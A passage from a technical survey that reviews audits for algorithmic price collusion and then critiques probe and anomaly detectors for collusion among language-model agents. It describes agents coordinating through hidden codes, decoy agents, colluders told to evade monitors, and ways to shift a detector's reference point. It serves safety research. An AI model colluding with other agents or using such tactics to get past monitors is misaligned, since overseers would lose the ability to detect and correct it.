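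Carissimo and colleagues simulated a million pairs of settings, 40 times each. They found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose $\eta = 0.12$, $\gamma = 0.22$ and $\varepsilon = 0.278$ and neither would gain by changing settings alone. Equilibrium prices are noisy and only slightly above competitive levels. Calvano and colleagues' learners reached steady high prices by gradually giving up random trials, but doing so is not a best response in this game. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers must tune their algorithms together to reach steady high prices, and that this is explicit collusion between people.

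Their proposed audit uses only the two sellers' prices. The auditor checks whether the prices are noisy, whether they are similar across the two sellers, and whether their average is near the bottom of the range. If any answer is no, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the designers competed. To turn these checks into statistical tests, they suggest measuring the largest gap between the observed distribution of prices and a simulated one, much as Hespanhol and Aswani do with residuals.

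The simulated prices come from learners, but Carissimo and colleagues only outline the test, without numerical cutoffs or error rates. Two shops that post the competitive price every day would fail it, because their prices aren't noisy. A comparison of distributions would miss any coordination that leaves each seller's own distribution unchanged, which a later section discusses. The benchmark is also odd, because at the equilibrium each seller permanently charges a random price in more than a quarter of all rounds. Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is that they don't know which algorithms companies use.

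Luo and colleagues give a further reason for doubt. Their players choose among pretrained policies and rules for adapting those policies during play. They tested Q-learners, language models and a family of methods that favour options whose value is still uncertain. When sellers had equal costs, each of the three had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. Self-interested designers can therefore end up with high prices, so proof that each acted only in its own interest would not show that the market is competitive. Unequal costs made collusion much weaker among the Q-learners.

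### Looking for the punishment itself

If an authority can query the pricing policies directly, it can search for punishment without waiting for a price war. In the preliminary draft *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) freeze both sellers' policies and find the price each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. They then draw an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that would follow.

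The two-price market has four such pairs. For the sellers that punish a cut with one round at 1.47, "both high" leads back to itself, a cut by either leads to "both low", and "both low" leads to "both high". For competitive sellers, all four pairs lead straight to "both low". Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the place where play settles the attractor, and two of their measures separate these graphs well:

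- Maximum betweenness is the largest number of pairs whose route to the attractor runs through one particular pair outside it, counting that pair itself. It is 3 for the punishing sellers, because every detour passes through "both low", and 1 for the competitive sellers.
- Attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that enter the attractor, including its own. It is 2 for the punishing sellers and 4 for the competitive ones.

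The measures were developed on 101 equilibria known from theory and then tested on strategies that algorithms had learned. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 possible prices each, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured correlated with betweenness at +0.67 and with in-degree at −0.67. The signs stayed the same with a different learning algorithm, and when the sample included pairs of policies that had trained with other partners, among which collusion mostly broke down.

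This is the most thorough trial on learned strategies among these audits, but a correlation doesn't measure the share of collusive cases an audit would catch, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff for raising an alarm. Some of the correlation also comes from pooling learners that weighted future rewards very differently. The correlation for betweenness was only +0.27 among learners with $\gamma = 0.5$ and +0.73 among those with $\gamma = 0.95$.

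The method fails when any price cut leads to low prices forever, because the high price then sits in a small, separate part of the graph and the larger part looks competitive. In 27 of the 28 theoretical equilibria that the measures class as competitive, the threat of permanent punishment sustained a higher price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that learned policies rarely punish permanently. A more awkward problem is that the graph has no price labels. If both sellers charge 1.92 whatever happens, all four pairs lead to "both high", and the graph has the same shape as the competitive one. The number of questions can also grow rapidly, from 225 price pairs for two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one round to over 11 million combinations for three sellers that remember two rounds.

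The measure in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* can work from the sellers' actions alone. The auditor sorts the rival's past prices into cuts and non-cuts and compares how the seller responded to each. The total variation distance between the two sets of responses is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\pi(a \mid \text{cut}) - \pi(a \mid \text{no cut})\bigr|$$

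where $\pi(a \mid \text{cut})$ is the probability that the seller charges $a$ after a cut. The distance is 0 for a seller that ignores its rival and 1 for one whose responses to cuts and non-cuts never overlap.

For two sellers with fixed policies, the paper proves that any threat strong enough to sustain the high price makes this distance at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$. Here $\Delta$ is the loss that punishment inflicts on the seller that cuts its price, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest profits possible in a round. In the two-price market with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Delta$ is 11.5 and profits range from 11.8 to 36.6, so the lower bound is about 0.046.

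Many punishers would score far higher, but a signal that small could easily be hard to distinguish from noise. The experiments estimate the distance from the last 500 rounds. If half of those rounds follow a cut, and an honest seller is equally likely to pick any of 15 prices, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.13.

The paper tests its measure on learners, but as a training penalty that reduces the seller's reward in proportion to the distance. The researchers also fed the learners invented experiences in which price cuts went unpunished. Together, these steps reduced the captured share of the profit gap from 88% to below 1%, while the penalty alone had only a partial effect. This is decent evidence that learned collusion depends on something the distance tracks, but it doesn't show how often an audit using the measure would flag an honest seller.

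Once a cartel has settled and the random trials stop, the price record may contain no cuts and no punishments, because a threat that works is rarely carried out. An auditor would have to force a cut or query the policy directly. Even then, two sellers that charge the monopoly price whatever happens would have a distance of zero. The paper added the invented experiences because of this possibility.

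### What an audit should condemn

These audits reach different verdicts partly because their designers define collusion differently. The table shows the results of four of the measures on the same few markets, assuming the auditor knows the sellers' full policies and profits.

| Market | Price above competitive | High swap regret | Strategy graph | Response to cuts (TV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92; a cut brings one round at 1.47 | Yes | Both sellers | Looks collusive | Above zero |
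| Both charge 1.92; a cut brings 1.47 forever | Yes | Both sellers | Looks competitive | Above zero |
| Both charge 1.92 whatever happens | Yes | Both sellers | Looks competitive | Zero |
| Random seller against a settled no-regret learner | Yes | Random seller only | Not defined for random prices | About zero |
| Both charge 1.47 whatever happens | No | Neither | Looks competitive | Zero |

The argument for condemning high prices is that customers pay them whatever the cause. Courts, however, have read the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, as requiring an express agreement. The main objection to condemning high prices alone is that a remedy would be hard to enforce. Carissimo and colleagues quote an American appeals court that thought parallel high pricing undesirable but found it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. A judge who ordered a firm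 to charge less would have to decide how much less, and so would become a price regulator. High prices may also reflect high costs.

Firms can follow a rule based on regret, which is to respond well to the prices their rivals actually charge. If all of them follow it, prices become competitive. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a market where one firm follows the rule and still profits from near-monopoly prices. To break up that market, an authority would have to condemn the second firm for posting prices that take no account of its rival, even though that is the most profitable thing it can do. A court would probably not call that a conspiracy.

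Anyone who wants to condemn the punishing strategy can point to a rule in the software that makes competition unprofitable, and an authority could order the firm to remove it. Some legal scholars have gone further and proposed banning any algorithm that bases its prices on rivals' past prices. Carissimo and colleagues consider such a ban unrealistic and not necessarily good for customers. An order to remove punishments would not affect the third and fourth markets in the table, because neither involves punishment. The wider ban would apply to the learner in the fourth market, but not to the sellers in the third, who ignore each other's prices.

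Carissimo and colleagues would hold the designers responsible, because joint tuning is a human act that existing law can recognise. They are most concerned about cases where one platform supplies pricing software to competing sellers, because that platform has an interest in tuning all of it together. When firms choose their software separately, it is risky to infer joint tuning from high prices, given the collusive equilibria that Luo and colleagues found.

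Swap regret is the best starting point for an authority that knows costs and demand, provided the audit covers every seller. It flags all four high-price markets in the table but not the competitive one. It cannot distinguish collusion from a seller's incompetence, though, so a flag justifies examining the policies or forcing a price cut, but not yet a penalty.

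## What does a detector learn from colluders who were told to collude?

Auditors of pricing algorithms can compare prices with an economic model of competition. No such model exists for language-model agents that discuss a hiring decision or review a software change, so researchers usually build a detector from examples. They collect messages or activations from agents that collude and agents that don't, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

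The classifier learns whatever separates the groups, which need not be collusion. Suppose every colluder in the training data received a secret brief and acted on it, while no honest agent received one. Let $I$ be 1 for an agent that received the brief and $D$ be 1 for an agent that decided to act on it (both are 0 otherwise), and suppose the detector's score is

$$s = aI + bD$$

Since $I$ and $D$ are equal for every agent in the data, colluders score $a+b$ and honest agents score 0. Any split of that total between $a$ and $b$ fits the data equally well. A detector with $b=0$ responds only to the brief, yet it separates the two groups perfectly. Testing it on an agent that received the brief and refused would expose the flaw, because that agent would score as high as any colluder.

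Mohsin and Rahman point to this gap in the tests of two published detectors. Rose and colleagues train a probe on colluders and honest agents. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, which measures how far an agent's activations lie from the average for normal agents. In both cases the experimenters gave harmful instructions or data to every agent the detector was supposed to catch, and to none of the others. Earlier work had found similar problems in single models. Kumar (2026), for example, found that deception probes responded to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive.

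### Agents that refuse the brief

Mohsin and Rahman added agents that receive the colluders' brief and turn it down, to separate the effect of the brief from that of the decision to collude. These refusers get the same private text word for word, plus a note saying they have decided not to go along. They are therefore scripted too, and 681 of their 706 private replies were refusals. The free-choice agents described earlier appear in a separate set of 900 episodes, in which every agent offered the scheme has the same prompt.

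The committee task reuses 50 scenarios from Rose and colleagues' benchmark, with groups of three to eight agents. At least one agent, and at most all but one, is told to collude in the first, second or third round. The open model Qwen3-14B plays every agent. In a second task, a review board decides whether to accept a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a password written into the code, and the colluders push for approval. Mohsin and Rahman report 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review episodes in their benchmark, but their main committee comparison uses 2,900 (1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest episodes). They wrote each instruction in five wordings and scored every episode with a probe trained on neither its scenario nor its wording.

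The first version of the benchmark had no refusers or other lookalikes, and a probe reached a perfect AUROC on it. But the probe scored failed attempts as high as successful ones. It also flagged a "colluder" with no partners every time, so it can't have been detecting cooperation.

A probe works on an activation $h = \phi_W(\text{context}, X)$, which depends on the model's weights $W$, on everything in its context and on the text $X$ that it writes. If two groups of agents differ in several of these respects, a high AUROC may come from any of them. Mohsin and Rahman list what each comparison can identify:

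| Comparison | What differs, apart from the agents' own words | What a high score could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and ordinary honest agents | Brief, goal, decision | Any of these |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal, decision | Any of these |
| Colluders and refusers, with the brief and private messages removed | Nothing | Only what the agents wrote |
| Colluders that acted on the brief and colluders that didn't | Decision | The decision |
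| Free-choice agents that joined and that refused | Decision | The decision |
| Agents with a trained-in goal and agents with honest fine-tuning | Weights, goal, decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of the training examples |
| Any episode scored after the vote | Outcome | The outcome |

Even where the decision to collude is the only apparent difference between agents, nobody assigned it at random, so those that colluded may have differed in other ways from those that refused.

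### Scoring after the vote

An attempt in the committee task succeeds if every colluder votes for the target option. A detector that sees the votes can therefore find successful collusion without knowing anything about the agents. Mohsin and Rahman tried the rule "flag the episode if anyone voted for the target" and got an AUROC of 0.990. The rule catches nothing before the vote. Two language models that judged the public conversation scored 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it.

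Rose and colleagues' main tests also score episodes after the vote. How much this matters depends on the task. In code review, honest boards also approve some of the flawed changes, so the vote rule caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.98. Mohsin and Rahman therefore count every attempt, successful or not, and score it after the last round of discussion, before anyone votes. All their committee results below use this timing, except those for the live alarm.

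### Colluders against refusers

Mohsin and Rahman could not access the votes, so they trained a probe on their own data using Rose and colleagues' method. Its AUROC was 0.46 for distinguishing colluders from agents who refused to collude, no better than guessing, and 0.60 for distinguishing colluders from agents who coordinated honestly in private. So many honest agents with a private brief scored high that the probe detected only 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

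AcMAS did little better. Its code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented the detection step. They averaged the activations from 100 normal messages to get a reference point $\mu$ and scored each agent's activation $h_i$ by its cosine distance:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \frac{h_i \cdot \mu}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

The detector's AUROC was 0.930 for separating colluders from ordinary honest agents but 0.568 for separating them from refusers. At the threshold that worked best on labelled attacks, it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Xu and colleagues built AcMAS to find agents that an attacker has compromised, and an overseer may well want to know that an agent has received a malicious instruction even if it refused. But their AUROCs, which were above 0.97 in every test, are not evidence that the detector recognises collusion.

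Colluders were easy to tell apart from ordinary honest agents without any access to the model. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size scored 0.883. Mohsin and Rahman had decided in advance to call the comparison solvable without the model if such a classifier reached 0.90, which is within the margin of error. The same classifier scored only 0.542 when separating colluders from refusers.

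One remedy is to include refusers and other lookalikes among the probe's honest training examples. Mohsin and Rahman's "hard-negative probe", trained this way, separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the refusers' prompts contain a refusal note that the colluders' prompts lack, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting a brief without that note.

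Mohsin and Rahman checked this by deleting the brief, the note and the private messages from the context and running the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the repeats, to 0.746 for code review and to 0.774 and 0.797 for two larger models on the committee task. Of these repeats, only code review met the criterion they had set beforehand, a drop to 0.75 or below.

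The drop in this test shows that the probe needs the private context, but not whether it uses that context to detect an instruction or a decision. Without the brief, the model processes a colluder's message as if an honest agent had written it, so removing the brief also removes any internal trace of a decision about it.

The brief alone was often enough to trigger the probe, which flagged 59% of episodes in which the colluders had the brief but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. It flagged 90% of episodes in which the colluders acted on the brief and 5% of episodes with refusers.

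Results from the free-choice agents are more mixed. The hard-negative probe ranked joiners above refusers with an AUROC of 0.86. On a scale where the average honest message scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation, refusers averaged 2.17 and joiners 4.92. In the formula above, these averages give $a \approx 2.2$ and $b \approx 2.7$, so the choice accounts for at least as much of the score as the prompt does, contrary to Mohsin and Rahman's conclusion that most of the score follows the prompt.

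Both findings fit the explanation that Mohsin and Rahman favour, that the probe detects a collusive goal the agent holds and has not refused. When they erased the probe's direction from the activations while colluders were writing, successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, whereas erasing a random direction did not reduce them. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude, which suggests that the direction represents something colluders use but not the decision to collude.

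### How much the public messages contain

Researchers often justify probes by showing that they beat monitors that see only the text. Here, the best text monitor, a language-model judge, caught 25% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the hard-negative probe caught 86%. Mohsin and Rahman asked how much of this gap a better text monitor could close. They had a language model label which option each message argued for, then checked 60 of the labels and found that 97% matched the majority view of three people.

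In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier that received every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of all attempts and none of these silent ones. The probe caught 77% of the silent attempts, largely because the activations contain information about the brief that is missing from the public messages. Most silent attempts failed, and only 19% of successful attempts were silent, but an overseer would still want to know about them.

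The 5% ceiling applies only to monitors that track positions, although Mohsin and Rahman describe it as a limit on what the public record can reveal. Their language-model judge caught five times as many attempts from the same public messages, so tone or phrasing must also carry some evidence.

An overseer who can read the agents' prompts could look there for the instruction to collude, and would have little need for a probe that detects it indirectly. The probe would be more useful when the overseer can't see the instruction, for instance because someone hid it in a document that an agent reads, or because the agent acquired the goal in training.

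### Choices and trained-in goals

A probe trained on free-choice agents cannot use the brief to tell joiners from refusers, because both received it. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a decision probe on the clearest cases, agents that agreed in private and voted for the target. On scenarios it had not seen, it separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated scripted colluders from scripted refusers once the brief was no longer in the context, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the hard-negative probe. The messages therefore carry some trace of the decision. With a looser definition of joining, based on the vote alone, the AUROC was 0.62.

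The decision probe is a weak alarm. It caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Reaching the 45% mentioned in the first section required adding several kinds of honest agents to the training examples. Adding more joiners hardly helped, raising recall from 10% with 160 examples to 14% with 674. Agents who coordinated honestly caused the worst false alarms, so the probe may partly detect that an agent has agreed to something in private.

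Mohsin and Rahman used the agents with a trained-in goal, introduced in the first section, to test whether a probe can detect collusion when the agents have no written brief. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on honest coordinators' replies, then ran both models on ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the collusive fine-tuning voted for the target 96% of the time and the others never did. The hard-negative probe, trained only on agents with written instructions, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995. The decision probe reached 0.928, and a classifier trained on the public messages from these same episodes reached 0.807.

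The result also held for messages that colluders wrote before any of them had argued for the target in public (0.991). Many had already argued for it in private by then, but the score was still 0.970 on the 133 messages written before they had done so. The decision probe fell to 0.668 on those 133 messages, with a margin of error that extends down to 0.5.

Setting a usable threshold was harder. At the threshold from the main benchmark, the hard-negative probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups with honest fine-tuning and 28% of groups with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught 14% of the colluding groups.

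This is the study's best evidence that a probe can detect a shared goal without an instruction to collude, but the goal still came from a script. The probe may respond to a writing style that the model learned from the scripted colluders' replies. The honest fine-tuning controls for the general effects of training, but not for that style.

Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that it remains open whether probes can detect collusion that a model develops by itself. They applied their probe, without retraining it, to transcripts from Shi and colleagues, whose agents had colluded openly without being told to. The probe's AUROC was 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89.

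### An alarm during the conversation

Mohsin and Rahman also turned the hard-negative probe into a live monitor, which updates each agent's score after every round and raises an alarm when the highest score passes a threshold. It caught 93% of attempts before the discussion ended, with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The alarm usually came in the same round as the brief, as one would expect if the probe detects the brief itself.

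To identify suspected colluders, the monitor looks for the group of agents whose scores stand out most from the rest, a method called a scan that a later section explains. The quality of those scores limits how well the scan can work. Before the vote, the monitor identified the coalition almost perfectly without knowing its size, but Mohsin and Rahman caution that this mostly reflects which agents received the brief.

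Honest agents with a private brief scored higher than expected when the wording was new to the probe, so the threshold had to be set on episodes with a wording left out of training to keep false alarms at the intended rate. Moving the probe between the two tasks barely changed how it ranked episodes, but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

Warning the agents about the monitor also shifted the scores. With the threshold fixed, recall fell from 87% to 71% when all agents knew that a monitor was examining their messages and internal states. It fell to 55% when the colluders' prompt also asked them to evade the monitor. False alarms also fell almost to zero, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

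### Learning only what honest agents do

One response to these problems is to train a detector without examples of collusion. The detector could learn how honest agents behave and flag any departure, including forms of collusion that nobody has thought to script. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a detector for groups of agents that answer questions together over several rounds. It needs only the agents' messages and a map of who can write to whom.

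BlindGuard first converts each agent's reply into a vector $x_i$ that represents its meaning. It combines this vector with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole group, and a small neural network turns the combination into a summary $z_i$. To train the network without examples of attacks, Miao and colleagues take replies from honest agents and corrupt some of them with random noise $\epsilon_i$:

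$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha \lVert x_i \rVert \frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the noise is four-fifths as long as the original vector and points in a random direction. Training pulls the summaries of intact replies together and pushes the corrupted ones away from them. In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to the $N$ agents in the group:

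$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

In the main tests, the experimenters compromised exactly three agents in each group with malicious prompts, tool outputs or memories, and BlindGuard flagged the three agents it scored highest. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the attack and on how the agents were connected. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used BlindGuard as a baseline and reported a similar range. G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attacks, scored 0.94 or more throughout. But when it was trained on malicious prompts and tested on false memories, its AUROC dropped to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard's stayed between 0.73 and 0.79.

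That supports learning from honest behaviour, since the detector trained on known attacks lost most of its advantage over guessing once the attack changed. Training on noise seems to contribute less. When Miao and colleagues skipped it and applied the same score directly to the reply vectors, the AUROC on the false-memory attacks was only one to five points lower. On malicious prompts, the training helped more in three of the four network layouts and made detection slightly worse in the fourth. Much of BlindGuard's success therefore comes from compromised agents writing replies that differ in meaning from everyone else's.

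Colluders need not stand out in this way. Suppose $c$ of the $N$ agents collude, that members of each camp have a similarity of 1 to one another, and that the similarity between the camps is $q < 1$. The colluders' anomaly score then exceeds the honest agents' score by

$$\frac{(N-2c)(1-q)}{N}$$

This is positive only while the colluders are a minority. They were the majority in the OpenAI incident, so a score of this kind would tend to single out the agents that stayed out of the attack.

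Unusual behaviour is also often innocent. AcMAS defines its reference point from normal agents alone, much as this approach recommends, yet in Mohsin and Rahman's re-implementation it flagged 76% of the honest coordinators and 19% of the ordinary honest agents. Receiving a private brief is a departure from normal, whatever the brief contains. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard could flag honest agents just for reasoning in a different style from the rest of the group. When Xu and colleagues tested BlindGuard on attacks that imitated the style of ordinary queries or corrupted an agent's tools and memory, it caught about 60% of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 30% to 35% of the honest ones. Xu and colleagues were promoting AcMAS as a rival, and BlindGuard's results varied widely between runs, but a false-alarm rate that high would make an alarm nearly useless.

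*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on ordinary mistakes by groups of agents. The best detector trained only on normal actions reached an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.88 for the best one trained on labelled errors. Mistakes are not collusion, but here too, training only on normal behaviour worked much less well than training on examples of what the detector was supposed to find.

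A detector for learning agents may also have no honest period to learn from. If the agents began to collude during training, records of their normal operation already contain the collusion. AcMAS can update its reference point after each round, giving 30% of the weight to agents it has just cleared. Colluders that change their behaviour slowly enough could pull that point toward themselves, and Xu and colleagues leave defences against this to future work.

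Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on collusion. They told one compromised agent to output something unrelated to the question, as a decoy, while its partners argued more subtly for the wrong answer. After three rounds in groups where a central agent relayed every message, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time without a defence, 20.0% with G-Safeguard and 17.3% with BlindGuard. In a separate test of evasion, they gave compromised agents the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while defending the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84.

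Both tests made the attackers harder to find, but the experimenters wrote the decoy and the disguise, and no agent changed its tactics after BlindGuard caught it. A coalition that learned from reward would have little reason to keep an off-topic decoy that didn't help. It might instead learn tactics like those in the cases Miao and colleagues report BlindGuard missing, where malicious agents stayed on topic and added plausible caveats. For example, when asked how likely a pupil was to have to hand in his homework, they said that substitute teachers often collect it anyway.

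## Do such detectors work when nobody gave the instruction?

Rose and colleagues trained probes on instructed colluders and then tested them on agents that nobody had told to collude. Their benchmark, NARCBench, contains three environments, all with instructed colluders. One supplies the training data, and the other two measure how well a detector works on unfamiliar tasks.

### Three environments with instructed colluders

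The training environment, Core, is the same set of 50 committee scenarios that Mohsin and Rahman used. In the original version, each committee has four agents. In a colluding run, two of them first agree in a private channel on how to push the worse option. Rose and colleagues kept a colluding run only if both colluders voted for that option and their messages showed signs of coordination, which left 36 of the 50.

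Transfer contains six other kinds of task, with six scenarios each. In one, a programmer submits code with a hidden security flaw, and a friendly reviewer comments only on its style. In another, two journalists push a shared article toward a chosen slant, a little further each round. These schemes often fail, and honest reviewers almost always catch the flawed code. An attempt counts as collusion here even if it fails, and a manual check found genuine attempts in 30 of the 36 colluding runs with the model Qwen3-32B.

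Stego is the blackjack task described in the first section. The card counter and its partner invent a new code for each of 20 sessions. In one code, a complaint about the weather meant the count was low, and enthusiasm about the table's luck meant it was high. Such messages give a text monitor little evidence of collusion. After seeing examples from Core, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 colluding sessions without false alarms. With no examples or description of the threat, it flagged every session, including the 20 honest ones. It separated colluding from honest sessions perfectly only after seeing examples of card-counting talk.

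### From four scores to one

The probe scores each agent by how far its activations lie along the direction that separates colluders from honest agents in Core. An overseer needs one number for the whole group, and Rose and colleagues tried five ways to compute it. In the formulas, $s_{[1]}$ is the highest of the four scores and $s_{[4]}$ the lowest.

- Peak Suspicion is the highest score, $s_{[1]}$.
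- Deception Split is the gap between the top two and the bottom two, $\tfrac12(s_{[1]}+s_{[2]})-\tfrac12(s_{[3]}+s_{[4]})$.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the variance, range and mean of the scores, along with the Deception Split, to a small classifier.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and averages the cosine similarity between every pair of agents' activations.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents' full activations in order of their scores, compresses them to 50 numbers and trains a classifier on those.

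Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Peak Suspicion is 2.0 and Deception Split is 1.8. If a single honest agent scored 2.0 by chance and the other three scored 0, Peak Suspicion would still be 2.0, but Deception Split would drop to 1.0. However, computing Deception Split requires knowing how many agents collude. A later section covers likelihood-ratio tests that search over groups of different sizes.

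The table gives the AUROC of each method when trained on Core with Qwen3-32B. The last two columns cover the environments without instructions, which the next subsections describe.

| Method | Core | Transfer | Stego | Verdict | Exploit-Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Deception Split | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.512 | 0.737 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.495 | 0.565 |
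| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.728 | 0.649 |

The Core scores come from subject areas left out of training. Rose and colleagues repeated the first three columns with three other models. The best method for each model scored between 0.72 and 0.93 on Transfer and at least 0.99 on Stego, but it wasn't always the same method. Some of the averages include tasks where the ranking was reversed. On the Transfer task where agents write, test and deploy software, Peak Suspicion scored 0.32 with Qwen3-32B, meaning it usually rated honest groups as more suspicious than colluding ones.

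The gap between the two environments is larger in recall at 1% false alarms. With Llama-3.1-70B, the model with the best results overall, Activation Alignment caught every colluding session in Stego. The best method on Transfer with the same model, Deception Split, caught 38% of the colluding runs. Transfer has only 36 honest runs and Stego only 20, so a single false alarm would exceed 1%, and these figures are in effect recall with no false alarms.

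Detection can also get worse in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight agents instead of four, Deception Split's AUROC on Transfer fell from 0.88 to 0.575 and Peak Suspicion's fell from 0.84 to 0.506. But on Stego, both scored 1.00 with eight agents.

### Why blackjack was easy

Surprisingly, the hidden code, which defeated most text monitors, was the easiest collusion for the probes to find. Rose and colleagues suggest that encoding and decoding a secret signal changes how agents process the conversation. The code failed in four of the 20 colluding sessions, where the partner's bets didn't rise with the count, but several methods still separated all 20 from the honest sessions.

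A simpler explanation is that the agents' prompts differ. Each colluder's prompt contains strict rules about forbidden words and getting caught, while the honest players' prompts contain instructions to chat and have fun. Activation Alignment would pick up any large difference of this kind, whether or not the agents were signalling.

In Core, Transfer and Stego, only the colluders are instructed to deceive, and the instruction is in their context when the activations are recorded. The environments differ in almost everything else, so the good results across them show that the probes still work when the task changes. They don't show whether the probes detect the decision to collude or only the instruction, the problem discussed in the previous section. Rose and colleagues trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half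 had been instructed to deceive, so this check can't rule out that the main probe detects the instruction.

### Verdict: accepting work that nobody could check

Rose and colleagues' first environment without collusion instructions is Verdict, which they took from Shi and colleagues. Two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug in the character count prevents each agent from sending enough of its work for the other to verify. Some agents accept the work anyway.

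The 48 runs produced 480 rounds, of which 229 were labeled collusive and 251 honest. A round was labeled collusive if at least one agent colluded, even though the paper's own definition of collusion requires a group of at least two to take the harmful action. The paper doesn't explain how it decided that an agent was colluding, but the most likely criterion is accepting work that couldn't be checked. Claude Sonnet 5 read what the agents wrote when they justified their verdicts and reflected on them, and found that they had put the collusion into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

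The three methods that use only the probe's scores did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. The direction learned from instructed colluders therefore did not help identify the rounds labelled as collusion. The two methods that did better, Sorted Concatenation (0.728) and Activation Alignment (0.638), use the full activations.

Rose and colleagues call their results outside the benchmark partial transfer. They give no recall for Verdict, but a rough estimate is possible if honest and colluding scores follow bell curves of equal width. Recall at 1% false alarms is then

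$$\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 2.33\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For Deception Split on Transfer with Llama-3.1-70B, where the AUROC was 0.92, the formula gives 37%, close to the measured 38%. For Sorted Concatenation on Verdict it gives 7%. On that estimate, partial transfer means that the best of five methods would miss about 13 colluding rounds in 14.

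Even the better results may not reflect collusion. The activations come from the reflection phase, which appears to follow the verdict. If so, an agent that has just accepted its partner's work has different text in its context from one that has just rejected it, and a classifier could pick up that difference. A baseline given only the text would help settle this. On Shi and colleagues' transcripts, as the previous section described, counting words worked far better than Mohsin and Rahman's probe. Rose and colleagues report no text-only baseline for Verdict. They also don't explain how they applied classifiers built for four agents to groups of two.

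The failures are just as hard to interpret. Perhaps the agents colluded without the internal state that a deceptive brief produces, in which case probes trained on instructed colluders look for the wrong thing. But the agents may simply have been careless, and Rose and colleagues say that they can't yet tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement. Suppose a share $m$ of the 229 rounds were innocent mistakes that look the same as honest rounds. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ would then appear to score

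$$(1-m)A + \tfrac{m}{2}$$

If half the rounds were mistakes, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75. But about 97% of the rounds would have to be mistakes to lower Deception Split's score from 0.88, which it reached on Transfer, to 0.512. Verdict would then contain almost no collusion to detect, which is hard to rule out because the agents put it into words only twice.

Verdict also differs from Core in the task and the number of agents, so the missing instruction isn't the only possible cause of the drop. Telling some of the agents in Verdict to collude would separate these explanations. If the probe detected the instructed agents but not the others, the instruction would be the most likely reason the probe succeeded in NARCBench.

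### Four agents that shared a solution

The second environment, Exploit-Share, imitates the message board from the OpenAI incident. An agent can find a note asking for help and post a solution for others to use. Rose and colleagues did 1,152 runs, each with four GPT-OSS-120B agents. At least two agents read the note in 153 runs, and only four agents, each in a different run, posted a solution.

The five AUROCs, from 0.554 to 0.737, are somewhat higher than Verdict's, but with only four positive cases, the scores could be due to chance. A detector that guesses at random on so few positives will score between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 19 tests out of 20, however many honest runs there are.

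The probe was also trained on a different model from the one it was tested on. An activation in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 numbers and one in GPT-OSS-120B has 2,880, so Rose and colleagues cut the longer vectors to fit. The numbers in the two models have no shared meaning, so there is little reason to expect a direction learned in one to mean anything in the other. Rose and colleagues describe the test as exploratory, and it provides almost no evidence that the probe transfers.

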